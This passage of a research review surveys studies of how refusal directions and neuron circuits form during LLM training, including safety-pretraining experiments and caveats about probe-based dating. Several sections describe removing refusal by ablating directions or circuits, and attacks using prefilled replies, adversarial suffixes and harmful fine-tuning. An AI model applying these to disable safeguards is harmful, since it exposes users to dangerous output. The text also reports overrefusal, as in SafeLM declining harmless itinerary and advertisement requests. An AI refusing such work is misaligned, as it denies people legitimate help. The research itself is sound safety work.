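A larger problem with treating this as evidence about the direction's origin is that Labunets made these measurements on the Instruct model, which already had a refusal direction. If that direction controls refusal, a training step that makes refusal more likely should use it, whatever created it. It would be much more informative to repeat the measurement on the base model and check whether the movements predict the direction found after SFT.

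The explanation also covers only supervised training and only the first word of the reply. That is reasonable for a direction that appears by SFT, but the explanation can't account for why ablation became more effective after DPO. It also doesn't explain how a model learns to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. If training pushed every activation towards "I'm sorry", the model would refuse everything, unless the push depended on something like the harmfulness signal that pretraining had already produced.

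### Teaching a model to refuse chemistry questions

Labunets also ran a controlled experiment that fine-tuned a separate model on each of five versions of the training data. Each version paired 40 ordinary chemistry questions, which the Instruct model normally answered, with refusals. The refusals began in one, four, eight, 12 or 16 ways, depending on the version, and each opening was equally common within its version. Labunets compared the models at the first checkpoint where they refused at least 60% of the questions.

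When refusals had more varied openings, the activations behind refusal were less concentrated and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals. This is the best support for the explanation, because the questions stayed the same and only the refusals changed. The wording of refusals can therefore affect how much refusal depends on one direction.

Labunets also tracked refusal step by step during training for the models with eight and 16 openings. Ablation had its largest effect around the time refusal first reached its maximum, then became less effective. At the peak, ablation reduced the refusal rate by 55 percentage points with eight openings and by 37.5 with 16. With 16 openings, the effect had two smaller peaks instead of a single large one.

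Dependence on a single direction can therefore rise and fall within one short fine-tuning run, even while the model keeps refusing. Testing only the final SFT checkpoint could miss the peak. OLMo 2's SFT model may resist ablation because its training continued well past such a peak, but this is a guess. The chemistry experiment started with a model that could already refuse and trained it on a few dozen questions, one at a time. It shows refusal spreading to a new subject, which may differ from how a refusal direction forms in a base model.

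### Refusal circuits before safety training

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for refusal neurons rather than a refusal direction. It defines a refusal circuit as a small set of MLP neurons that can produce refusals when all other MLP neurons are off and the attention layers are intact.

They searched for circuits in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The search leaves the model's weights alone and gives each neuron a switch, called a mask. It then adjusts the masks to minimise

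$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\text{circuit}) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comply}}(\text{everything else}) + \lambda\,(\text{size of circuit})$$

The first term rewards the circuit for refusing harmful requests by itself, the second rewards the model for answering them without the circuit, and the third keeps the circuit small. The coefficients weight the three terms. Each search used 100 harmful requests and only 50 updates to choose among more than a million neurons.

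The intact models refused about 48%, 35% and 16% of harmful requests from BeaverTails, which the search had not used. The circuits, which contained less than 1% of the neurons, refused every request, while the models without their circuits refused none. The reported rates of 48.04% and 35.15% seem inconsistent with an appendix that describes this test as using 50 prompts, which could only give multiples of 2%.

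Yu and colleagues then ablated the circuits on 159 requests from HarmBench. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random neurons in each part of the model.

| Model | Refusals: intact | Refusals: no circuit | Refusals: random ablation | Harmful answers: intact | Harmful answers: no circuit | Harmful answers: random ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 0% | 38% | 48% | 91% | 49% |
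| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 1% | 23% | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 36% | 1% | 42% | 42% | 88% | 35% |

These results show that a small set of neurons can be necessary for refusal. The ablated models still gave harmful answers, so ablation hadn't just reduced them to nonsense. But ablating randomly chosen neurons also removed more than half of Qwen's refusals and nearly doubled its harmful answers, so much of its refusal was easy to disrupt. Each comparison used only one random selection of neurons, so it's hard to say how typical these figures are.

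The third row is the Instruct version of Mistral, not a base model. The appendix lists the Mistral circuit and its ablation results under the Instruct version, and Yu and colleagues say elsewhere that the base version doesn't reliably follow the instruction format. The causal evidence for refusal circuits before post-training therefore comes from two models, both recent enough that their pretraining data could contain chatbot refusals.

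### Would the circuit refuse everything?

The circuits' perfect refusal rate is less convincing than the ablation results, because a network that replied "I'm sorry" to every prompt would also refuse 100% of harmful requests. The search used only harmful training prompts, so it never penalised a circuit for refusing harmless requests. Yu and colleagues later test harmless prompts on models they have fine-tuned, but they report no such test of the isolated circuits.

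Indiscriminate refusal is a realistic possibility. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that six models trained only on refusals to harmful prompts, in five categories of harm, refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts but also 18.6% to 99.2% of benign ones. That experiment changed the weights, while Yu and colleagues only switched neurons off, but the incentive was much the same.

Even a circuit that refused selectively might not be one that the base model uses. Switching off more than 99% of the MLP neurons puts the network into a state that it never enters on ordinary text. The optimisation may have found neurons that happen to produce refusals in that state, much as the intervention in Makelov and colleagues' toy network activated a dormant pathway. Searching for a circuit that answers the same harmful requests with an arbitrary reply, such as a recipe, would help test this. If that search worked equally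 well, the discovery of a refusal circuit would reflect the flexibility of the search more than any refusal mechanism in the base model.

The ablation results are better evidence, but Yu and colleagues also optimised the masks to produce these results, since the second term rewards compliance when the circuit is removed. Random neurons are a weak baseline. A comparison with neurons that the same method had selected for controlling something else would be fairer.

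In another experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse while updating only the neurons in a circuit. Across four SFT runs in Llama, this reduced harmful answers on HarmBench to an average of 5.5%, compared with 20.3% when they updated the same number of random neurons. Updating circuit neurons also worked better than updating random ones in the other two models, but there they used different circuits from the ones they had ablated.

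The neurons are evidently a good place to train refusal, but this doesn't show whether the base model already used them, and the resulting refusals could be narrow. On 200 harmful requests worded similarly to harmless ones, fine-tuning only Llama's circuit reduced harmful answers from 64.5% to 62%. Fine-tuning without this restriction reduced them to 50.5%, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests (18.8% compared with 1.6%).

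### Following a circuit through fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues next trained the Llama base model on refusals and extracted a circuit at each of the first 20 or so checkpoints. Every search after the first started from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint (a "warm start"). To compare two circuits, $A$ and $B$, they divided the number of neurons in both by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

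The table converts their results into shared neurons for two circuits of 10,000 neurons each.

| Comparison | Overlap $J$ | Shared neurons out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive checkpoints, early | 0.98 | about 9,900 |
| Consecutive checkpoints, late | 0.78 | about 8,760 |
| Base model and later checkpoints | about 0.60 | about 7,500 |
| Independent searches, same checkpoint | 0.26 | about 4,130 |

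The overlap between consecutive checkpoints fell smoothly, and Yu and colleagues conclude that refusal circuits change gradually during safety training. But two searches on identical weights found circuits that differed more from each other than the base model's circuit differed from those found later in training. Their overlap of 0.26 is still far above chance, which is below 0.01 for circuits this small. The searches seem to find some of the same neurons, perhaps because any circuit needs them to produce fluent English, but differ in the other neurons they select.

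The warm start makes the measured change hard to interpret. A short search that starts from the previous circuit will tend to end near it, even if the model has changed a great deal. The search may also move away from that circuit when the model hasn't changed at all. To separate these effects, researchers could repeat the chain of 20 searches on one fixed checkpoint. If the overlap also fell to about 0.78, the apparent drift would come from the search. Yu and colleagues don't report this control.

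The falling overlap between neighbouring checkpoints is also surprising. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced, it means that the circuit changes faster as training continues, whereas studies of fine-tuning usually find the largest changes at the start.

These results are compatible with the stable direction in OLMo 2. Many neurons can add to the activation along the same direction, so training could replace some of them without changing the direction. The two studies also cover different periods. Yu and colleagues studied changes during one SFT run, while the released versions of OLMo 2 capture the model only before and after SFT, so they don't show how the direction formed in between.

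### What closely spaced checkpoints show

Several other groups have measured refusal during fine-tuning, but mostly in models that already refused. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recomputed the refusal direction at checkpoints while three aligned models went through further instruction tuning. The direction drifted gradually in all three, with the largest change early on, for example in the first pass through the data. So a refusal direction can change orientation after it forms, although it kept its orientation in the later stages of OLMo 2.

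The checkpoint from which a training stage starts probably affects the refusal direction it produces. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary SFT, SFT with reasoning, and a preference method called ORPO in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other two, though the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning. In OLMo 2, by contrast, DPO and reinforcement learning continued from a model that had already been through SFT, which could explain why the refusal directions from its later stages agree. Different training from the same base model might have produced a different direction.

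Recomputing a direction at every step can also be unreliable. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) tried updating the refusal direction during fine-tuning but found it "very unstable". The updated direction often failed to both cause refusals when added and prevent them when ablated, so the paper's method uses one direction computed in advance. The training deliberately interfered with the refusal direction, which may have made the problem worse. Still, large changes in a direction between checkpoints could reflect a poor estimate more than a change in the model. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a direction's similarity to its original version separately from its control over refusal.

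Checkpoints may need to be only a few steps apart. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) studied how narrow fine-tuning can make models misbehave more broadly. When all the weights were trained, the shift in activations along directions for character traits levelled off by step 10 in all four model families. Refusal might develop more slowly, but if it changes as quickly, a study that saved its first checkpoint at step 100 could miss the whole change.

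It also helps to test harmless prompts at each checkpoint. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) did this for models trained only on refusals and for models trained on a mixture of refusals and answers, but it measured only behaviour, not directions. A study combining these approaches would save checkpoints every step or two during a base model's first safety fine-tuning. At each checkpoint, researchers would measure refusal of harmful and harmless requests, then add and ablate both that checkpoint's own direction and the one from the end of training. No published study appears to have done this.

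### Several directions in one model

A model may also have more than one refusal direction, each from a different point in training. Coalson and Hong (2026) deliberately created such models in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They started with chat models that already refused, found a direction that controlled refusal in each one, and trained the model to refuse without it. They repeated this ten times, each time blocking all the directions found so far.

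In the final version of Llama-3-8B, several directions from different rounds could still cause refusals. Three of the ten, when added individually, made the model answer fewer than 10% of harmless requests. When Coalson and Hong ablated all ten together, harmful answers rose only from 0% to 1%, so the model had another way to refuse. In a comparison model, where each round blocked only the newest direction, the same ablation raised harmful answers to 97%.

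The older directions therefore survived while new ones formed, although only the first five were noticeably active on harmful prompts. Ordinary post-training doesn't seem to produce such independent directions, since ablating one usually disables most refusals. But the experiment shows that a new refusal direction can become effective without replacing an earlier one, so a checkpoint study that tracks only the strongest direction could mistake a change in which direction is strongest for the formation of refusal.

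## Putting refusal examples into pretraining data

Researchers who study public checkpoints cannot control the training data, which may have included refusals from the start. Some groups have instead pretrained their own models and chosen whether and when to include text that teaches refusal. In the most thorough attempt, *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 600 billion tokens and treated harmful web text differently for each version.

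### Turning harmful web pages into refusals

Maini and colleagues scored web text for harm on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 5, then used a language model to rewrite the harmful text instead of only deleting it. The model turned text that scored 1 to 3 into educational material that kept the facts and explained the risks. In one example, a page about postcards of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism.

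The researchers turned text that scored 4 or 5 into RefuseWeb, a collection of dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses. In each refusal, the second speaker acknowledges the request, declines it, explains why it is harmful and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative. To add variety, the researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. They also rewrote the dialogues as articles with a moral lesson, which they call moral education data.

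For some versions of the model, the harmful training text also had a special marker inserted at a random 5% of positions. These versions learn to predict the marker when text is harmful. A decoding method called SafeBeam generates several candidate continuations at once and repeatedly uses these predictions to discard the half that the marker is most likely to follow.

### Safety before and after fine-tuning

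Maini and colleagues tested base models by converting harmful requests into unfinished text for the model to continue. The attack success rate, the share of prompts that led to harmful output, was 44% for the model with standard pretraining and 11% for the one with safety pretraining.

That is a large difference, but the test doesn't measure refusal directly. A base model can avoid a harmful continuation by changing the subject or writing nonsense. The comparison also combines several changes to the data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from RefuseWeb.

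All the models then received the same kind of instruction tuning, which included examples of refusal, and their attack success rates fell to nearly zero. The differences between the models returned after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unrelated to safety. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds to the data in the row above.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after maths fine-tuning |
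|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| + rewritten text that had scored 1–3 | 33.6% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |

Adding harm markers as well lowered the rate to about 8%. Adding the markers only during instruction tuning gave about 30%, so including them in pretraining mattered.

In Maini and colleagues' figures, moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 percentage points, less than the refusal dialogues (8.5) or the rewritten text (10.2), though they credit it with the largest gain. The order could matter too, since each addition had less room for improvement than the one before.

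The model that saw only harmless text in pretraining learned to refuse during instruction tuning, but it lost more of that behaviour afterwards. One possible explanation for the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is that this model had a weaker representation of harm, so post-training had less to connect refusal to.

### A verdict after every passage

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) taught models to judge the safety of text as they write it. The researchers split each pretraining document into passages of up to 100 words and used a small safety classifier to label each one. They inserted a short note with the word "Safe" after each safe passage. If a passage was unsafe, they wrote "Unsafe" and the type of harm in the note, then ended the document with a marker. A model that learns this pattern should stop writing soon after it produces something harmful.

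They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of filtered educational web text and tested the base models on the prompts that Maini and colleagues released.

| Base model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No reflections | 9.89% |
| Safety reflections | 2.92% |
| Safety reflections with a short hint linking consecutive passages | 1.01% |

The reflections clearly changed the base model's behaviour before any fine-tuning. But the ordinary base model's 9.89% is lower than the 11% that Maini and colleagues reported *with* safety pretraining, so the rates aren't comparable between the two studies. The training data and the amount of training differed, and the scoring may have differed too.

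The behaviour also resembles refusal less than RefuseWeb's dialogues do. A reflecting model can start to comply, label its own text unsafe and stop, without declining the request or giving a reason.

Whether this behaviour persists depends on post-training. Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without reflections in the fine-tuning data, then tested them with two attacks. One supplies the first 20 characters of a harmful reply for the model to continue, and the other searches for a nonsense suffix that makes the model comply. The table gives the share of replies that complied with the harmful request.

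| Reflections in pretraining | Reflections in fine-tuning | Supplied opening | Nonsense suffix (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| yes | no | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| no | yes | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| yes | yes | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Reflections in pretraining gave no protection when followed by ordinary fine-tuning, and the model did worse against nonsense suffixes. But when fine-tuning also included reflections, the model that had seen them in pretraining was the most robust. Pretraining had evidently taught the model something useful, which it used only after fine-tuning with reflections. Testing only the model with ordinary fine-tuning could wrongly suggest that pretraining had taught it nothing about stopping.

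The protection against fine-tuning attacks was more limited, because it depended on the developer mixing a few of the original examples into any new fine-tuning data and prompting the model to begin a reflection. Without both measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning.

### What refusal in an ordinary base model can show

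These experiments show that a base model can learn refusal-like behaviour from its pretraining data, without post-training. An ordinary base model that refuses a request may therefore be imitating examples in its data, so we can't conclude that general language learning produced the refusal.

RefuseWeb suggests that refusal examples don't have to come from chatbot transcripts. A dialogue in which a teacher refuses a student's request also demonstrates refusal, but a search for phrases such as "As an AI" would miss it. This may help explain why LLaMA 1 refused harmful requests even though its web data predate ChatGPT.

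The opposite inference also has problems, because models can learn to do things that their data never demonstrate. Li, Tang and colleagues showed this using a fictional medical world with made-up drugs and effects. The training text could state that a drug causes heart failure, since a patient might need to know, but the researchers removed every text that started from the harm and named a drug to cause it. They then trained the model to refuse requests for such drugs. The model still gave the harmful answer 30.6% of the time when they supplied the start of its reply, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning, so it had learned to name a drug for a given harm from texts that stated the link only in the other direction.

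Refusal might generalise in the same way. A model could learn to decline harmful requests from stories about people who say no, combined with what it has read about crime and danger. To test whether refusal needs direct examples, researchers would need to train matched models with and without them. Maini and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but their instruction tuning taught every version to refuse before the stepwise comparison.

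### Starting the interventions later

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing of safety interventions in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They used the same data interventions and model size as Maini and colleagues, but trained on harmless text alone until a chosen point in a 600-billion-token run.

| Interventions start after | Tokens before the start | Tokens remaining |
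|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 0 | 600 billion |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion |
| 100% (never) | 600 billion | 0 |

With ordinary decoding, the base models were safest when the interventions started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and least safe when there were no interventions. In the 60% run, any safety the interventions added must have come in the last 240 billion tokens. A model can therefore learn safer behaviour well after it has learned grammar and many facts. Starting the interventions at the beginning of pretraining worked best only with SafeBeam, which relies on the model's predictions of the harm marker.

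Sam and colleagues suggest that starting early might teach the model shallow rules before it has good representations of language, but they didn't test this. They also introduced refusal dialogues together with rewritten text, so the experiment doesn't isolate when refusal forms. They evaluated finished models, so we don't know whether the behaviour appeared within a few hundred million tokens of the switch or took most of the remaining run.

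### What happened to the directions

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate safe from harmful web text using the final layer's activations. Earlier interventions made the two easier to separate, in both base and instruction-tuned models. The effect was small without harm markers and larger with them. We'd expect this because a model that has to predict a marker in harmful text needs to represent whether the text is harmful.

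However, the earlier start may not be the cause, because models that started earlier also saw more of the intervention data. Sam and colleagues note that more of this data didn't consistently make models safer, so quantity alone can't explain their safety results. Quantity could still explain the probe results, because separation improved as the interventions started earlier and the amount of data increased. The probes also classified web pages, not requests, and the study didn't test steering. It therefore provides evidence that the data can change how well probes detect harmful content, but not that it changes a direction that controls refusal.

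A study of toxic language provides some causal evidence. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. Compared with the model trained on no 4chan text, the model with 25% 4chan text had toxicity probes that were on average only about one percentage point more accurate, but more of its attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) had especially accurate probes.

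Steering showed a much larger difference. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' continuations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Pretraining data | No steering | Weak steering away from toxicity | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| With 10% 4chan text | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on data that included toxic text was more toxic by default but much easier to steer away from toxicity. Weak steering did little damage to its general ability to predict text, though strong steering did more. The benefit shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the data.

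Li, Chen and colleagues propose that a concept that is rare in the training data must share its direction with other concepts. They tested this in a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 features with four coordinates. For each feature, they measured the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's. For rare features, this similarity started higher and fell as they became more common. If harmfulness works the same way, a model trained on heavily filtered data might form a distinct harmfulness direction later, or not at all. That would fit the poor result for the model trained only on harmless text, but toxicity is a property of language and may not behave like the harmfulness of a request.

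Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) found in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* that refusal depended less on a single direction in models whose pretraining combined several interventions. They tested only 100 prompts per model. They also used the instruction-tuned versions, which had already been trained on further refusals, so the result can't show whether a refusal direction existed at the end of pretraining.

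These experiments show roughly when the behaviour appears, but they don't date the refusal direction. The staggered runs would be useful for dating it because the researchers know exactly when the first refusal dialogues appeared. If a direction that can induce refusal formed soon after the switch in each run, at 120 billion tokens in one and 360 billion in another, its timing would depend on the data. If it formed at the same point in every run, including the one with no refusal dialogues, general language learning would be the better explanation.

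### Refusing harmless requests

The interventions had little effect on general ability. Training on unfiltered text gave an average score of 42.8% on standard benchmarks, compared with 42.9% for the full set of rewritten, refusal and moral education data. Reflections lowered a similar average from 47.6% to 46.8%.

The evidence on excessive refusal is less consistent. Maini and colleagues mention a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction, but their results show no apparent loss on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics. Sam and colleagues found that intervening earlier slightly improved compliance with ordinary requests under standard decoding but modestly increased refusals with SafeBeam.

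SafeLM, the public model from the safety pretraining project, did less well in an outside test. Li, Tang and colleagues gave it 300 ordinary requests, and it complied with 88.7% of them, compared with 93.7% for their own baseline and 96% for their model with reflections. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, SafeLM scored 13%, less than half the baseline's score. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute this to "severe overrefusal", though SafeLM's different instruction-tuning data could account for part of the gap. But SafeLM's answers to the ordinary requests beat a reference model's answers 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the baseline's.

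SafeLM was clearly wrong to refuse some harmless requests. It refused to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate, and an advertisement for nappies on the grounds that the product was for children. It had learned the form of an explained refusal, with a reason and an alternative, but applied it to requests that weren't harmful. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that pretraining has connected refusal to harm, unless the same model also answers harmless requests.

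## What a probe curve can show about gradual and abrupt change

A direction forms gradually if a measure of it, such as AUROC or the effect of steering, rises over a long stretch of training, and abruptly if most of the rise happens in a short stretch. To quantify this, researchers can report how much training lies between the points where the measure has completed 10% and 90% of its rise. "Long" and "short" are relative, and the useful comparison here is with how long the model's capabilities take to develop. For example, a rise that takes 50 billion tokens is abrupt compared with a skill that takes 200 billion, but gradual compared with one that takes 5 billion.

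The choice of axis also affects whether a change looks gradual or abrupt. Suppose AUROC is 0.5 after 1 billion tokens and rises by 0.05 each time the amount of training doubles, reaching 0.9 at 256 billion. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling has the same width, this is a straight line. On a linear axis, half of the rise happens by 16 billion tokens, about 6% of the way through, so the curve looks like a jump followed by a plateau. Both graphs are accurate, but a direction and a capability need to be compared on the same type of axis.

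### Jumps from pass marks

Suppose a model always writes its most probable reply, so it refuses a request whenever its probability of refusing is above 50%. During fine-tuning, its average probability of refusing five harmful requests rises by 10 percentage points every 100 steps. The numbers in this table are made up.

| Step | Average probability of refusing | Refusals if all five requests are within 4 points of the average | Refusals if the requests are 12 points apart |
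|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 35% | 0 | 1 |
| 300 | 45% | 0 | 2 |
| 400 | 55% | 5 | 3 |
| 500 | 65% | 5 | 4 |
| 600 | 75% | 5 | 5 |

The average probability changes at the same steady rate whether the requests are similar or varied. Yet refusal seems to switch on between steps 300 and 400 when the requests are similar, and rises evenly when they are varied. The sharpness of the jump reflects how alike the requests are, and reporting the probability itself would avoid this problem.

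A stricter test can also greatly change when a model appears to acquire a skill. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested how well models pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. At the end of the main pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 ranked the correct form first on 53% of prompts but wrote it on only 17%. In the released model, the figures were 69% and 30%. If the threshold for having the skill is success on half of the prompts, the model had it by the end of the main stage when judged by ranking, but still lacked it at release when judged by writing.

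AUROC has a milder version of this problem, because it measures only ranking. If two classes have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, gaps of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 standard deviations between their means give AUROCs of 0.50, 0.76, 0.92, 0.98 and 1.00. A gap that grows at a constant rate therefore produces a curve that rises quickly and then flattens, so a plateau near 1 doesn't show that the direction has stopped developing.

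### Jumps from missing checkpoints

The next table shows made-up AUROCs for two models, one that changes gradually and one that changes abruptly.

| Step | Gradual model | Abrupt model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 40,000 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 60,000 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 80,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 200,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A researcher with checkpoints only at steps 0, 100,000 and 200,000 would get 0.50, 0.90 and 0.90 for both models. Only one model changed abruptly, though both curves would appear to jump. To show that a change took at most 20,000 steps, a researcher needs checkpoints on either side of it that are no more than 20,000 steps apart.

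Uneven checkpoint spacing can also distort a graph. In the harmfulness series, the interval between Olmo 3 checkpoints increases tenfold twice. If a graph spaces the checkpoints evenly, a direction that changes at a constant rate will seem to speed up tenfold at each increase. Pace and colleagues warn readers about this.

Averaging has the opposite effect and can hide real jumps. If five training runs each jump from 0.5 to 0.9 at a different step, their average climbs in five small steps of 0.08. The same can happen when a researcher averages over facts or kinds of harm that a model learns at different times.

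### Different rules, different dates

Researchers can also use an algorithm to date a change, but different algorithms give different dates. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained OPT, a model design from Meta, on 100 million words and tested it on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. They measured how much higher a probability the model gave to correct sentences than to incorrect ones, since this continuous gap can reveal changes that accuracy misses. They used two methods to find the training step at which the gap shifted.

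In a run of 30,800 steps, the model got nine kinds of contrast right only later in training. One method dated their shift to step 20,367 on average, and the other to step 6,994. By the second method, these nine shifted at about the same time as the other two groups, which averaged steps 6,234 and 6,798.

The first method tries every way of splitting the checkpoints into an earlier and a later group, and picks the split with the largest difference between the two average scores. On a perfectly steady rise, every split gives the same difference. For example, if six checkpoints score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, splitting after the first gives averages of 1 and 4, after the third 2 and 5, and after the fifth 3 and 6. A little noise then determines which split the method picks. Because the method reports a change point even when the rise is steady, a reported change point is not by itself evidence of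 abrupt change.

### Learning without a change in the probe

Studies that use probe curves to estimate when a model acquires a concept assume that the probe improves at that point. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that nobody has independently validated this assumption. They propose a second measure, Concept Energy, which estimates how strongly next-token prediction depends on the directions that encode a concept.

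At each checkpoint, they trained a probe for a concept and took the directions it relied on. They also computed the gradient of the prediction loss, which shows which small changes to an activation would alter the loss most. If the probe uses $k$ directions in a space with $d$ coordinates, and these capture a share $\pi$ of the total squared gradient, the concept's engagement is

$$\log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

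Random directions would capture a share of about $k/d$, which gives an engagement of zero. For example, ten directions in a space of 1,000 coordinates would capture about 1% by chance. If they capture 8%, the engagement is 3. Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation for a control probe, trained on labels they had assigned to words at random. If the control probe's directions capture 2%, its engagement is 1. Concept Energy is the first engagement minus the control's, which is 2 in this example.

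Researchers tracked 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of name, across 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. The first clear peak in Concept Energy, their measure of the training signal, came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 concepts in the 410-million-parameter model and nine in the 1-billion-parameter model. Those counts fall to eight and seven if the highest peak is used instead, and to four in each model if the signal is dated to the point at which half of the total energy has accumulated. The claim that the training signal comes first therefore depends heavily on how researchers define when it occurs.

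About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and Concept Energy could keep changing after probe performance had levelled off. Training pressure on a concept can therefore continue while its probe curve is flat.

Concept Energy would not solve the word-overlap problem in the Olmo 3 harmfulness series, because it takes its directions from a probe and will track wording if the probe does. Wang and colleagues also caution that Concept Energy doesn't show whether the model uses a concept.

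### Interventions during training

Much of what a probe can detect may have little effect on the model's output. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues studied eight checkpoints from each of seven models. They split the activations into components and searched for a small weighted set that would preserve either the activations or the model's predictions. They then put the reduced activations back into the model.

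Preserving the predictions took 6.6% of the components, compared with 73% for preserving the activations. With the smaller set, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, even though the reduced activations matched the originals barely better than a constant average. A direction could therefore be easy for a probe to read and still lie mostly in variation that the model's next prediction doesn't need.

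Despite the study's title, Bernas and colleagues say that their results are not onset times, because they didn't set a level that counts as sufficient or track individual components across checkpoints. They also tested only one predicted token per text, so we can learn little from their results about longer behaviour such as refusing a request.

The effect of an intervention can reverse during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gave a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model sentences in which a name appeared twice, and replaced the activation at the second appearance with one from a matched sentence without the repetition. After 4 billion tokens of training, the replacement increased the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 0.04, but in the finished model it reduced that lead by 5.1. Intervening only on the finished model would have given the wrong idea of this activation's early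 effect.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compared probing, output and steering over the same period. The prompts listed pairs of words, such as "lock: balance" and "mutex: queue", then added distracting words and asked for the partner of one word. With six pairs, a random choice among the listed answers is right 16.7% of the time.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, probe accuracy rose from 26.1% at the first checkpoint to 97.2% at the last, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61%. The study found no clear difference in when the two began to rise. The model's accuracy began to rise after an estimated 15% more training than the probe's, but the interval ran from 21% less to 63% more. The probe was already above chance at the first checkpoint, so it must have begun to succeed before the study's first measurement.

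This complicates the idea that models represent things before they act on them. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, found that probes could detect task information before behaviour improved, with a clear gap on hard tasks. But if two curves start to rise together, the steeper one will still cross any fixed threshold first. This difference in steepness can't explain all of Xun's results, where probes were nearly perfect while the largest model's output was barely above chance. The size of the lag probably depends on the task.

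Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried to correct the model's wrong answers by steering. They pushed the activation towards either the correct word or the word the probe predicted, and used a random direction for comparison.

| Step | Wrong answers | Corrected by steering to the correct word | Corrected by steering to the probe's word | Corrected by a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
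| 8,000 | 298 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 271 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

When steered to the correct word, this model already responded strongly at step 8,000, but a researcher who steered only to the probe's predictions would conclude that steering became effective fairly late. The two interventions are identical whenever the probe is right, so the difference between 80% and 19% must come from cases where the probe chose the wrong word. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, steering to the correct word worked 13%, 46% and 87% of the time at the same three steps, so that model's response did develop more slowly. The steered layer also varied between checkpoints, and the data behind these comparisons aren't in the public release.

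These results make it more plausible that Xun's steering failed partly because it used a probe's direction. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.6 would probably also give a poor steering direction, even if the model could already respond to a truth direction.

Reusing a probe from another checkpoint can cause a different error. During RL on coding tasks, the accuracy of a probe trained on the base version of Olmo 3 fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. When the probe was retrained at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 79.2%, about half as far. A fixed direction can therefore seem to fade when the information has partly moved to a different direction.

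### Placing a direction among other skills

Token counts are hard to compare between models with different sizes and training data. An alternative is to ask which skills a model has when a direction appears. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills emerge in a consistent enough order for this to work. They evaluated models from four families on 91 short tasks, including copying, changing verb forms, translation and arithmetic, at about 20 checkpoints per model. They counted a skill as emerging at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

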